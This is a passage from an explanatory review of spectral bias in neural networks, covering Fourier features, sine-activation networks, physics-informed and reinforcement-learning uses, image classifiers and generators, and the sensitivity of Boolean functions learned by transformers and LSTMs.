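| CT, artificial test images (dB) | 16.75 | 26.89 | 28.33 |
| CT, brain images (dB) | 15.44 | 19.55 | 19.88 |
| MRI, brain images (dB) | 26.14 | 32.23 | 34.51 |
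| New views of a 3D scene (dB) | 22.41 | 25.28 | 25.48 |

The decibel scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios, where a 10 dB increase means a tenfold drop in mean squared error. Random Fourier features therefore cut the error to about a quarter on photographs and about a sixteenth on text, which has much sharper edges. They beat the positional encoding on every task, though by only 0.2 dB on the 3D scene.

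In the scan tasks, the network was trained on indirect measurements instead of the brightness of each point. For CT it had only 20 projections, which are sums of the density along parallel lines, and for MRI only about 13% of the Fourier coefficients. These measurements leave some frequencies unobserved, so the encoding also affects how the network fills them in.

The networks in these comparisons differ in size. With 256 waves, the first layer receives 512 numbers instead of two, so its weight matrix grows from 512 entries to 131,072. The extra weights can't explain the whole gain, since a mapping with just one sine and cosine per coordinate already added 2.4 dB on photographs. Still, a plain network with the same number of weights would have been a useful control.

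### Choosing the frequency scale

Both errors appear in a small example. The training samples are 0.05 units apart on a long line, and the target is sin(2πx) + sin(10πx), a broad wave plus a ripple with four samples per oscillation. The model encodes x with a very large number of random waves, and only its linear output layer is trained. In this simplified model, the eigenvalue for frequency k is proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²), plus contributions from higher frequencies that look identical at the sample points. The table shows how much longer the ripple takes to learn than the broad wave, and what the fully trained model outputs halfway between two samples when the target is instead the constant 1.

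| σ | Learning time of the ripple, relative to the broad wave | Output midway between samples (correct value: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

At σ = 1, the model effectively never learns the ripple. At σ = 20, it learns everything at the same speed, but the kernel is so narrow that a sample has almost no influence halfway to the next one. The output is a row of spikes that reach the right height at the samples and fall to nearly zero between them. The training error is zero, so the problem shows up only at held-out points.

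The same two errors occur in real networks, but they are less extreme because the layers after the encoding spread each wave's influence over neighbouring frequencies. Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2020), in *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks*, trained a network with σ = 10 on 20 samples of sin(πx) + sin(2πx). It matched all 20 samples but oscillated rapidly between them. On a target with a broad wave and a ripple ten times as fast, a network with σ = 1 learned the broad wave first, while one with σ = 10 learned the ripple first. The simplified model doesn't predict this reversal, which presumably happened because the network's limited sample of waves contained few slow ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that "spectral bias" is a bias towards the kernel's leading eigenvectors, whatever their frequency.

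*Fourier Multi-Component and Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) found the same trade-off in a more recent sweep of σ. The test error was about 10⁻² at σ = 1 and 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ at σ = 32, the best setting. At σ = 128, the training error was the lowest of all, at 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the test error was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, about twice that of the best setting. Setting σ too high therefore increased the test error far less than setting it too low, at least for that target function. The paper's own design, which composes several layers of fixed random waves, had a substantially lower test error than the best of these networks.

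The shape of the frequency distribution matters little. Tancik and colleagues drew frequencies from normal, uniform, log-uniform and Laplace distributions, and the standard deviation σ alone predicted the test error. Sixteen random waves did as well as a full set of 1,024. They also tried to avoid choosing σ by training B along with the weights, but the frequencies hardly moved from their starting values and the results didn't improve. Practitioners therefore usually try several values of σ and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data.

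### Networks made of sine waves

The other main fix puts sines inside the network. In *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020) replaced ReLU with sine in every hidden layer, so each layer computes sin(Wx + b). They called the result SIREN. Earlier attempts with periodic activations had not worked reliably. Sitzmann and colleagues attribute their success largely to how they initialized the weights, and they report that careless initialization led to poor accuracy and slow convergence.

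Sitzmann and colleagues draw each starting weight of a layer with n inputs uniformly between −√(6/n) and √(6/n). The input to each sine then has a standard deviation of about 1 at every depth, which keeps the frequencies from growing quickly from layer to layer. In the first layer, they multiply the weights by a factor ω₀ = 30, so that its sines complete several oscillations over the input range. This layer is in effect a set of Fourier features with trainable frequencies, and ω₀ has the same role as σ. They found that 30 worked for all their applications. *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), a review, stresses, however, that the activation and the starting weights work only when designed together.

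SIREN fitted a 300-frame video at close to 30 dB, about 5 dB better than a ReLU network. On a single image, a ReLU network with positional encoding also reproduced the picture accurately, so the main reason to prefer SIREN over Fourier features is its derivatives. The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so a SIREN's derivatives are well-behaved, and Sitzmann and colleagues could reconstruct a picture by training the network only on the picture's gradients. Well-behaved derivatives are also useful for solving differential equations.

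### Equations from physics

A physics-informed neural network is trained to approximate the solution of a differential equation. It takes a position and a time as input and outputs an estimate of the solution there. The loss measures how badly the output violates the equation at sampled points, plus how badly it violates the boundary and initial conditions. Such networks often fail on solutions with fine structure. Wang and his co-authors had earlier traced part of the trouble to an imbalance between the loss terms, some of which shrink much faster than others. Their 2020 paper shows that the input encoding is a separate cause.

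Their simplest test is a Poisson equation, u″ = f, with the solution sin(2πx) + 0.1 sin(50πx). A plain five-layer network had not found the solution after ten million steps, even though the small ripple in the second term contributes substantially to the loss. Taking two derivatives multiplies each wave's height by the square of its frequency, so the ripple is about 62 times as tall as the broad wave in f.

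A single set of Fourier features didn't solve the problem either. For values of σ from 1 to 50, the error ranged from 10% to more than 100% of the size of the solution. With σ = 1 the network learned mainly the broad wave, and with σ = 50 it learned the ripple but not the broad wave. Wang and colleagues then passed two encodings, with σ = 1 and σ = 10, through the same small network and combined the results in the last layer. The error fell to 0.14% after 40,000 steps.

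For equations that involve time, one design encodes space and time separately and multiplies the results. On a heat equation whose solution oscillates 250 times across the interval, this design had an error of 0.18%, while the alternatives tested all had errors of about 100%. On a wave equation, the design worked only when combined with rebalancing the terms of the loss during training, which reduced the error from 102% to 0.1%. Rebalancing without the separate encodings left errors of 88% or more.

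The more serious limitation is that Wang and colleagues knew the solutions in advance. They set σ = 200 for space in the heat equation because they knew how fast the solution oscillates. They acknowledge that this information may be unavailable for harder problems such as turbulence. When measurements of the solution exist, though, analyzing their spectrum can help researchers choose σ.

Newer work tries to make the choice of frequencies less arbitrary. The derivatives in an equation make the network learn some frequencies faster than others, so *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (2026) matches the starting frequencies to the differential operator. It reports more even convergence and better accuracy. In *Iterative Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Fourier-enhanced Features*, Wu, Aguiar and colleagues (2025) add the random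 waves to the network's internal representation, then alternate between training the representation and fitting the waves' coefficients. When the underlying model is linear, the second step is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and they prove that the alternation converges. They report better results than existing methods on standard benchmarks.

*RepNN* (2026) reparameterizes the weights instead of changing the input. This lowered the training loss by about four orders of magnitude on a function of four coordinates that oscillates faster towards the edges, but the comparison networks had no Fourier features. All of these gains come from the inventors' own tests. The 2020 encoding remains a standard baseline, for example in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (2026), which also notes the encoding's appeal when the solution has to be periodic.

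### Value functions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Many methods train a network to estimate a value function, which gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a state, with later rewards counting for less. The true values are unknown, so the training target is the immediate reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping. Researchers had blamed bootstrapping when the networks learned value functions poorly.

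Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) tested that explanation on a toy problem in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*. The state was a number between 0 and 1, the reward equaled the state, and each of two actions changed the state according to a random zigzag function with ten kinks. A network with four layers of 400 units fitted the value function badly after 400 passes through the data. It did just as badly when trained on the true values, without bootstrapping. Using 12 layers didn't help. The original network fitted well after 2,000 passes, while a four-layer network with Fourier features fitted perfectly after 400.

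The value function varies quickly because it adds up rewards over many future steps. Each step applies the zigzag again, so two nearby states can have very different futures. Yang and colleagues found that the high-frequency share of the value function grew with the number of steps and with the weight on later rewards.

They then tested simulated robots in the DeepMind Control Suite, a common set of benchmark tasks. They replaced the network's first layer with Fourier features with trainable frequencies, without increasing the total number of weights. The new network matched the old one with a quarter as many updates on a walking task and a sixth as many on a four-legged running task, where it cut the program's total running time by 32%. When the agents learned from camera images, the new network's average score was within the old network's normal variation, but its results varied less between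 runs.

Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, used almost the same layer for the opposite purpose. They argue that ordinary networks fit high frequencies too readily and so learn the noise that bootstrapping adds to the targets. They set σ very low, at 0.01 or 0.001 for tasks in which the agent receives its state as a list of numbers. With the same number of weights, their network did clearly better than the ordinary one on six of eight such tasks and slightly better on the other two. The gains were larger on four tasks with camera images. When they added noise to the targets, their network's performance fell less than the ordinary network's.

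Yang and colleagues instead argue that the main problem is underfitting of real signal. Neither paper settles the matter. The toy problem shows that a network can underfit a noiseless value function, but not that underfitting limits a simulated robot. Robustness to artificial noise doesn't establish that natural noise was the bottleneck. Both groups found that their networks could often learn without the delayed copy of the network that usually stabilizes bootstrapping. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a narrower kernel, which reduces interference between states, while Li and Pathak attribute it to smoother learning.

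The very low σ makes it doubtful that the two groups tested the same thing. For an input of ordinary size, sin(2π × 0.001 × x) is almost a straight line, and the matching cosine is almost 1. Li and Pathak also pass the raw input to the network alongside the waves. Their layer therefore starts out nearly linear, and its benefit may have little to do with oscillation. Testing a range of σ values from 0.001 upwards on the same tasks, with and without the raw input, would compare the two explanations more fairly.

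### Better inputs or bigger networks

In the toy value problem, tripling the network's depth did not help, but changing how one number was encoded helped as much as five times as much training would have. *Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) similarly describes spectral bias as a property of optimization rather than of what a network can express. This matters when extrapolating from small networks to large ones, because if loss falls slowly as training or network size increases, the input encoding may be the cause, and a trend measured with one encoding may not hold for another.

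Fourier features are hard to apply to inputs with many coordinates. With ten frequencies per coordinate, a complete set has 100 waves in two dimensions and 10^d in d dimensions. Random sampling avoids this exponential growth, but a sampled wave is useful only if it varies in a direction that matters for the task, and few random directions matter in a high-dimensional space.

A single σ also becomes a poor compromise when inputs have many dimensions. For two images of 784 pixels with random brightness values between 0 and 1, the squared distance averages 784/6, or about 131. With σ = 10, which was best for pixel coordinates, the kernel between them is practically zero, so the network learns nothing about one image from the other. To raise the kernel to 0.5, σ has to fall to about 0.016. A typical wave then completes less than a fiftieth of an oscillation as one pixel goes from black to white,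 which is too little to be useful for a target that depends sharply on that pixel. The same conflict exists for real images, although they are more alike than random ones.

Experiments with robots have had mixed results. Li and Pathak found that fixed random waves fell further behind trainable ones as the number of inputs grew. On their simulated humanoid, the agent learned only when the waves were trainable and it also received the raw input. Yang and colleagues, who also trained the frequencies, saw larger gains on tasks with more inputs, but needed about 40 waves for each input.

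Many successful uses on large inputs encode only a few coordinates at a time. Both reinforcement learning groups encoded each pixel's colour values separately in camera images. *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* (2026) does the same with the three spatial coordinates of each point in a 3D scan, so that a robot can make a sharp decision, such as whether to insert an object or reposition it first. This helps when small changes in individual positions or colours can change the answer. Encoding inputs separately doesn't help with a target such as the parity function, where the difficulty lies entirely in how the inputs combine. Each input is either +1 or −1, so its sine also has only two possible values, and the encoding is just a rescaled copy of the input.

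## Does the bias appear in practical image models, and does it help them generalize?

Image classifiers learn slowly varying functions more easily than rapidly varying ones, but a good classifier's output still changes sharply between classes, while varying little among images of the same class. Image generators also learn patterns in a definite order, which depends largely on how much each pattern varies across the training images. It is much less certain that this order is why trained networks do well on new images.

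### Measuring frequency in 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a classifier for it is a function of 3,072 numbers. A Fourier transform needs samples on a regular grid, and even with only two values per coordinate, that grid would have 2^3072 points, or about 10^925. The training set has 50,000 images. More computing power would not solve the problem. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that N data points are enough to distinguish at most N independent waves, while the number of clearly different low-frequency waves grows exponentially with the dimension.

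Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, got round this with two indirect measurements. One extends the test in which Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels of handwritten digits. For an image X, the wave is

S(X) = α(1 + sin(2πf(‖X‖ − mean ‖X‖))),

where f is the frequency and α keeps S between 0 and 1. With M classes, the label y becomes (1 − S)y + S/M, which takes some probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all of them. At S = 0.5 with ten classes, for example, the correct class gets 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. The researchers then subtracted the validation loss on labels with the wave from the loss on clean labels. This difference is larger for a network that has learned the wave. They compared networks by the lowest value it reached during training.

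Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with wave frequencies f from 0 to 0.1. The networks fitted the slowest waves almost immediately but did not learn the fastest ones in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more easily. When the researchers ran the wave along chosen patterns in image space, the networks learned it most easily along coarse patterns. They suggest this may be because natural images vary more along coarse patterns, which gives the network denser data there, but the convolutional architecture could also be responsible.

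This test measures how readily a network learns an artificial wave, not which frequencies it uses to tell cats from dogs. A separate test measures those by blending one validation image into another in 50 to 100 equal steps and recording the network's class probabilities at each step. The result is a function of one variable, which has an ordinary Fourier transform. The score is the share of the total amplitude at frequencies above 0.05, meaning faster than one oscillation every 20 steps. On artificial functions of known frequency, the score rose with the frequency, as it should.

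The CIFAR-10 experiment used 200 pairs of images from within each class and 200 from across each of the 45 pairs of classes. During training, the high-frequency share fell on paths within a class and rose on paths between classes. Better architectures, more training data and data augmentation all widened the gap between the two and improved accuracy. So did self-distillation, in which a new copy of a network trains on the outputs of an earlier one. Mixup, a form of augmentation that trains on blends of images, widened the gap and raised accuracy when the blending was mild, but narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy when it was strong.

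The team then tested ten networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The gap between the two kinds of path again widened during training. Within classes, the frequency fell for ResNets, a standard convolutional family, but rose slowly for CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. ResNet50 had higher frequencies within classes whose images were more diverse.

The idea that a network starts smooth and then adds ripples fits these results only on the paths between classes. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper that more data and Mixup make the learned function smoother. In the revised version, they report that more data and mild Mixup make it smoother within classes and sharper between them.

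The widening gap may reflect the classifiers' growing confidence more than a complicated boundary. A confident, accurate classifier gives nearly constant probabilities along a path within a class but switches abruptly once on a path between two classes, and even a single abrupt switch contains high frequencies. The blends are also not natural images, and Fridovich-Keil and her co-authors suggest using paths that stay closer to real photographs. Their measurements come from an older generation of classifiers, built in 2021 or earlier.

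### Amplitude before phase

The Fourier transform of a single image gives each wave in the image an amplitude and a phase, which is the wave's position. The amplitudes determine how strongly pairs of pixels are correlated, at least for textures that look alike wherever one crops them. The phases determine where the waves line up to form edges. Combining the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph produces an image that looks like a noisy bird.

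Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found that a small classifier uses amplitudes first and phases later. They trained a network with 30 hidden units to distinguish 16 × 16 patches of cotton from patches of lace. During training, they tested it on ordinary patches and on hybrids with the amplitudes of one class and the phases of the other, and labelled each hybrid by its amplitudes. At first, the network did equally well on both, so it was ignoring the phases. Later it got worse on the hybrids, which means the phases had begun to affect its answers.

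Learning amplitudes before phases is broadly consistent with the classic bias toward low-frequency functions. A classifier can detect a difference in pairwise correlations with a quadratic function of the pixels, whereas the phase signal that Ricci and colleagues analyze requires a fourth-degree function. On a high-dimensional sphere, fourth-degree functions include faster-varying harmonics than quadratic ones do. This order of learning doesn't correspond to an order of image frequencies, because every wave in the image has both an amplitude and a phase.

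To find out how hard phases are to learn alone, they constructed two classes of artificial signals, each with N coordinates. One class is random noise. The other is the same noise, except that the phase φ of one wave becomes

φ + ε sin φ + U,

where U is a random choice of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The term ε sin φ makes some positions of the wave more common than others, and the random quarter turns keep all the pairwise correlations unchanged. A single artificial neuron then has to distinguish the two classes. It sees each example once, and all waves have equal average strength.

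The neuron succeeds if its weights align with the altered wave. When the weights start at random, their alignment α is about 1/√N. The useful part of the loss is proportional to α⁴, so the slope that training follows is proportional to α³. For N = 100, α is about 0.1 and α³ about 0.001. If the classes had differed in their pairwise correlations, the slope would have been proportional to α itself, which is a hundred times larger. Ricci and colleagues prove that the neuron cannot learn the wave from far fewer than N³ examples, but does learn it from far more than N³ log² N. For a grey 32 × 32 image, N³ is about a billion.

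On real textures, phase learning lagged much less. This appears to be because waves in natural images have uneven amplitudes, which fall roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency. Setting all amplitudes to one made learning start much later. Giving the lace patches the amplitudes of the cotton patches instead sped learning up again, even though the amplitudes now carried no information about the class. The same pattern appeared with a ResNet18 on ten broad ImageNet categories and on CIFAR-100.

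Their explanation is that the neuron first aligns with the few strongest waves, whether or not these distinguish the classes, and then easily detects an altered phase among them. In a simulation with N = 300 and six strong waves, the neuron had aligned with the strong waves by about 100,000 steps. The loss began to fall after about a million steps, far fewer than N³ (27 million). In the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ricci and colleagues say they prove the speed-up, but the full paper gives the nearly linear rate only as a conjecture, because they haven't calculated how random noise affects the dynamics.

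The shortcut also works only if the altered wave is strong. In photographs the strong waves are the coarse ones, so the theory gives no reason to expect networks to quickly learn class information carried by the phases of fine detail.

### The order in which image generators learn

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. During training, it learns to estimate a clean image from a copy with added noise of strength σ. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) solves this training process exactly for a linear model, which multiplies the noisy image by a separate matrix for each noise level.

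Such a model responds only to the mean and the pairwise correlations of the training images. Its modes are the main patterns along which the images vary, and mode k has variance λₖ. The best linear model keeps a fraction λₖ/(λₖ + σ²) of each mode, so it discards patterns that are much weaker than the noise. For images with mean zero, the distance from this optimum shrinks over training time t as

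exp(−2η(λₖ + σ²)t).

At low noise levels, where the model fills in fine detail, the rate is close to 2ηλₖ. Wang and Pehlevan then followed image generation from start to finish and found that the training time for a mode to approach its correct variance in the generated images was roughly proportional to 1/λₖ, so a mode with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long.

If amplitudes fall as 1/f, variances fall as 1/f², and a wave ten times as fine takes about a hundred times as long to learn. This slowdown comes from the spectrum of natural images, since the model here is linear, whereas the same scaling in a ReLU network learning waves on a circle came from the network's kernel. If training stops early, the model gets the overall layout right but the details wrong. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that this might explain badly formed letters and fingers in generated pictures.

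The law also held in a nonlinear network with fully connected layers. It did not hold in convolutional U-Nets, a common architecture for image generation, where many modes emerged rapidly and almost together. In the linear theory, sharing filter weights across the image speeds up learning but does not change the order in which modes are learned. Wang and Pehlevan therefore attribute the difference to each filter covering only a small patch of the image. This exception considerably weakens the law as an explanation of how practical image generators learn.

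Diffusion models are also known to reproduce some of their training images. A model that minimized its training loss perfectly would generate only training images. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel to explain why models usually produce good new images long before they memorize old ones. During training, a model sees each image many times with different noise, so its inputs form clusters around the original images. The paper shows that the kernel's eigenvalues then split into two groups. Modes with large eigenvalues follow patterns that many images share, while modes with small eigenvalues follow the noise added to particular images. Fitting the small-eigenvalue modes leads to memorization.

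In their formula for learning time, a mode with eigenvalue λ takes a time of order nm/(dλ), where n is the number of images, d is the number of coordinates in each image, and m is the number of different noise samples the model sees with each image. The large eigenvalues are of order nm/d, so the model learns the shared patterns in a time of order 1, regardless of the number of images. The small eigenvalues are of order m, so memorization takes a time of order n/d. With ten times as many images of the same size, the model would learn the shared patterns just as quickly but take ten times as long to memorize the images.

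This calculation assumes a fixed kernel and a number of images proportional to d, but Urfin and colleagues found the same two groups of eigenvalues in U-Nets whose features changed during training. They also suppressed memorization in these networks by penalizing the modes with small eigenvalues. This is better evidence than a match between two timescales because it links memorization to particular modes.

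### Is late learning the reason networks generalize?

In the LessWrong post *resolving some neural network mysteries*, the blogger bhauth argues much more broadly that spectral bias explains why large networks generalize. These networks can fit random labels, so something other than their capacity has to explain why they generalize from real ones. A network that fits low frequencies first tends to give similar outputs to inputs that it represents as similar, so distances in its internal representation remain meaningful for examples it hasn't seen. Developers can adjust the range of frequencies it learns by balancing the learning rate against regularization. The argument has interested people who work on AI alignment, and the Alignment Forum's *Spectral Bias (ML)* page lists Quintin Pope's "QAPR 4: Inductive biases" under the topic.

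Two effects could make this claim true. The first is that if the slow modes contain mostly noise, stopping early keeps the noise out. Diffusion models and the noisy sine waves that Xu and colleagues used are good examples. The second effect remains even if training continues until every training error is zero. With a fixed kernel, squared error and a network whose output starts at zero, the final output between the training points depends on the kernel alone, regardless of the order in which the network learned the modes. A kernel that favours smooth functions produces smooth output between those points. The Fourier-feature model with σ = 20 did not favour smooth functions, and its output was badly wrong between samples even though its training error was zero.

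So in low dimensions, removing the bias can ruin generalization, but the narrow kernel causes the damage, not the timing of learning. This matters for bhauth's argument because classifiers often train until they make almost no errors on the training set. If they still generalize, late learning can't be the whole explanation.

bhauth proposes testing the theory with an activation function that has little spectral bias. The "hat" activation is zero for negative inputs, rises to 1 at an input of 1, falls back to zero at 2 and stays there. According to the post, a paper found that training loss fell much faster with the hat than with ordinary activations, but that test accuracy was much worse. If so, the result is what the theory predicts.

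The post links to this paper without naming it, but it is probably the one by Hong and colleagues. However, they cite earlier work in which the hat improved image classification accuracy, and they recommend it over ReLU for certain problems. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, another LessWrong post, also describes their findings as an improvement on some image tasks. The claim that the hat damages test accuracy therefore rests on bhauth's brief description, which is weak evidence.

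Hong and colleagues' theoretical argument that the hat activation removes the bias is more solid, at least for a network with one input and one hidden layer whose kinks stay fixed. With n ReLU units, the fastest mode learns on the order of n⁴ times as fast as the slowest, or 100 million times for n = 100. With hats of matching width, this ratio stays bounded for any number of units. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' comparison, in which hats avoided the ill-conditioning of ReLUs.

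Their experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the hat activation. They trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), and the tanh and ReLU networks learned the low frequencies first, while the hat network showed no such order. But they drew the hat network's starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.8, against 0.1 for the others. Xu and colleagues had removed the order in a tanh network by increasing the size of the starting weights alone, so part of the difference may come from the weights rather than the activation. In a test with two inputs, the hat network also had 15 times the learning rate of the ReLU network, so it is difficult to tell how much of any gain in speed came from the activation.

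Even a clean result would only partly test bhauth's claim, because a new activation changes the kernel, the effect of the starting weights and the functions that a network of a given size can represent. Worse accuracy would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't prove it, while better accuracy would show that the task doesn't require a strong preference for low frequencies.

The measurements on classifiers also count against the simple version of the claim. The more accurate networks in Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' study were smoother within classes but not between them. A preference for smoothness everywhere would have made them worse at separating the classes. bhauth partly allows for this by arguing that the best activation is the one whose spectral bias matches the problem. That version is more plausible but harder to refute, because a poor result with any activation could count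 as a poor match. Testing it would require an independent measure of which frequencies a task needs.

### Bias without gradient descent

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the bias in networks that nobody had trained. They drew weights at random and computed the network's output on a grid of points in two dimensions. They measured complexity by the average frequency of the output,

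C = Σ k aₖ / Σ aₖ,

where aₖ is the size of the component at frequency k. They also measured how well the outputs compress and how high an order of polynomial one needs to describe them. The three measures agreed closely.

Almost every random ReLU network computed a slowly varying function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. But with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the functions became much more complex as the researchers made the network deeper or the weights larger. Residual connections, which skip layers, kept complexity low for every activation. Layer normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. The researchers found broadly similar effects in the sequences generated by untrained transformers.

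These results fit earlier evidence from Rahaman and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues that only a small fraction of possible weight settings produce rapidly varying functions, so randomly chosen weights almost never do.

Teney and his co-authors use this to reinterpret an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who had found networks that fit the training data without using gradients to search for them. These networks often generalized about as well as trained ones. Teney and colleagues could reproduce the result with a different loss function, but not with a network they had designed to treat all frequencies equally. With random weights, that network's output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but the trained network was practically useless on new data.

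This is the best evidence that a network can generalize without learning low frequencies first, because a random search has no order of learning. It doesn't show that gradient descent contributes nothing in ordinary training, and Teney and colleagues say that their results don't invalidate earlier work on its biases. Most of their networks were also small.

In the kernel regime, the two explanations are hard to separate because the architecture and the random starting weights determine the kernel's eigenvalues, which set the learning times under gradient descent. Outside that regime, the explanations can have different implications. Teney and colleagues found that width had no effect on the complexity of random networks, but the wider classifiers in the 2021 study fitted high frequencies more readily. The functions that a network computes with random weights therefore only partly indicate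 how fast it learns others.

Teney and colleagues also trained some networks. Each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly on all three tasks, but they generalized only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations generalized on all three after the researchers tuned a factor that multiplies the input to each activation. Tasks with smaller divisors needed a larger factor. In a test of shortcut learning with coloured digits, the same factor influenced whether networks relied on the colour or the digit.

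They also trained a network whose architecture favours simple functions, starting from weights that already computed a complex function. Gradient descent still did not arrive at a complex solution, which suggests that the architecture influences the result throughout training and not only through the initial weights.

*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* accepts spectral bias as a partial explanation, because the important features of real data tend to vary slowly, but it raises two objections. First, the bias seems to come largely from the activation function. The random-network experiments partly support this, though they show that residual connections and normalization matter too. Second, shallow and deep networks both have the bias, so it can't explain why deep networks work better. The experiments with random ReLU networks strengthen this objection, since adding layers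 hardly changed the complexity of the networks' functions. The post suggests that depth helps with tasks that break down into successive steps. A shallow network has to produce its answer in one step, much as one might estimate a missing entry in a table from the entries around it.

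## What corresponds to frequency when the input is text?

Words don't vary continuously the way a pixel's brightness does, so a function of text can't oscillate in the ordinary sense. The usual substitute for frequency is the number of symbols on which the output jointly depends. A function behaves like a fast wave if changing any one symbol changes the output, and like a slow wave if most such changes make no difference. For strings of bits, this analogy becomes an exact Fourier analysis, which is why most of the theory is about bits.

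### Fourier analysis on strings of bits

Write a string of n bits as x₁, ..., xₙ, where each bit is +1 or −1. The waves are now products of bits, such as x₂ or x₁x₄x₅. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of these products in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ_P λ_P ∏_{i∈P} xᵢ,

where P runs over all sets of positions and λ_P is the weight of the product for that set. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, written |P|, and it plays the part of frequency. Changing one bit at random flips the sign of a degree-1 product with probability 1/n, but it always flips the product of all n bits.

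The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit changes that alter the output. Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that the average sensitivity over all inputs can be computed directly from the Fourier weights. If the output is always +1 or −1, the average sensitivity is Σ λ_P² |P|, which is the average degree of the products when each counts in proportion to its squared weight.

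The majority of three bits shows how this works. Its expansion is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Each squared weight is 1/4, so the average sensitivity is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Direct counting gives the same number. Changing one bit never alters the answer for the two unanimous inputs, but two of the three possible changes alter it for each of the other six. That makes 12 changes across 8 inputs, an average of 1.5. The parity of three bits is the single product x₁x₂x₃, with weight 1 and degree 3. Changing any bit flips the parity, so its average sensitivity is 3.

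The functions move further apart as strings get longer.

| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| First bit only | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Random function (expected value) | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Parity | 3 | 101 |

Degree also helps explain learning speed in the kernel account. Suppose a kernel depends only on how many bits two inputs have in common. Its modes are then the products of bits, and all products of the same degree share an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of all the products add up to a fixed total, K(x, x), so a degree with many products must have small eigenvalues. With 40 bits there are 91,390 products of degree 4, so each one's eigenvalue is at most 1/91,390 of the total. This counting argument doesn't explain why full parity is hard to learn, because full parity is the only product of degree 40.

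### Transformers against recurrent networks

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer processes every position of a text in parallel, and its attention layers give each position a weighted average of information from the others. The previous standard was recurrent networks, of which the LSTM is the best known. They read one symbol at a time and update a memory.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers and LSTMs before and after training. For the untrained comparison, they gave thousands of networks random weights and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When they drew the weights from a wide range, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. With the smaller starting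 weights that practitioners use, both had low sensitivity, though transformers still had somewhat lower sensitivity than LSTMs. This result for bit strings parallels Teney and colleagues' finding that most random ReLU networks compute slowly varying functions.

They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until the training error was zero. Sensitivity rose in both during training, much as the frequency of a network's output rises when it learns to fit a curve. The transformers ended at a much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs, even though both had fitted the same labels.

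Two parity tasks show a sharper contrast. On the parity of all 40 bits, with 30,000 training examples, LSTMs generalized easily and transformers struggled to fit even the training data. An LSTM only has to remember one bit and flip it each time it reads a 1. On sparse parity, where the answer is the parity of four fixed positions and the other 36 are irrelevant, transformers generalized well, while LSTMs fitted the training set perfectly but scored about 50% on new strings, which is chance. The transformers generalized perfectly even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

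In some runs, a transformer learned the four-bit parity from 2,500 examples. That is too few for a learner with a fixed kernel. Its output is always a combination of 2,500 functions, one for each training example, and the 91,390 possible four-bit parities are mutually perpendicular. On average over those parities, it can capture at most 2,500/91,390 of the target, or about 2.7%. The transformers must have changed their kernel to fit the task, which is feature learning. With 1,000 examples they overfitted in every run, and when five of 100 positions were relevant, Bhattamishra and colleagues never got good generalization.

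They write that a preference for low sensitivity may be related to the success on sparse parity, but is not a direct explanation of it. Two of their results also count against a general difference between transformers and LSTMs. When the strings varied in length, the two did about equally well on similar tasks. On two collections of reviews labelled as positive or negative, sensitivity rose during training as it had with bits, but the transformers did not consistently end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. So the rise in sensitivity carries over to real text better than the difference between architectures does.

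### Why transformers rarely find sensitive functions

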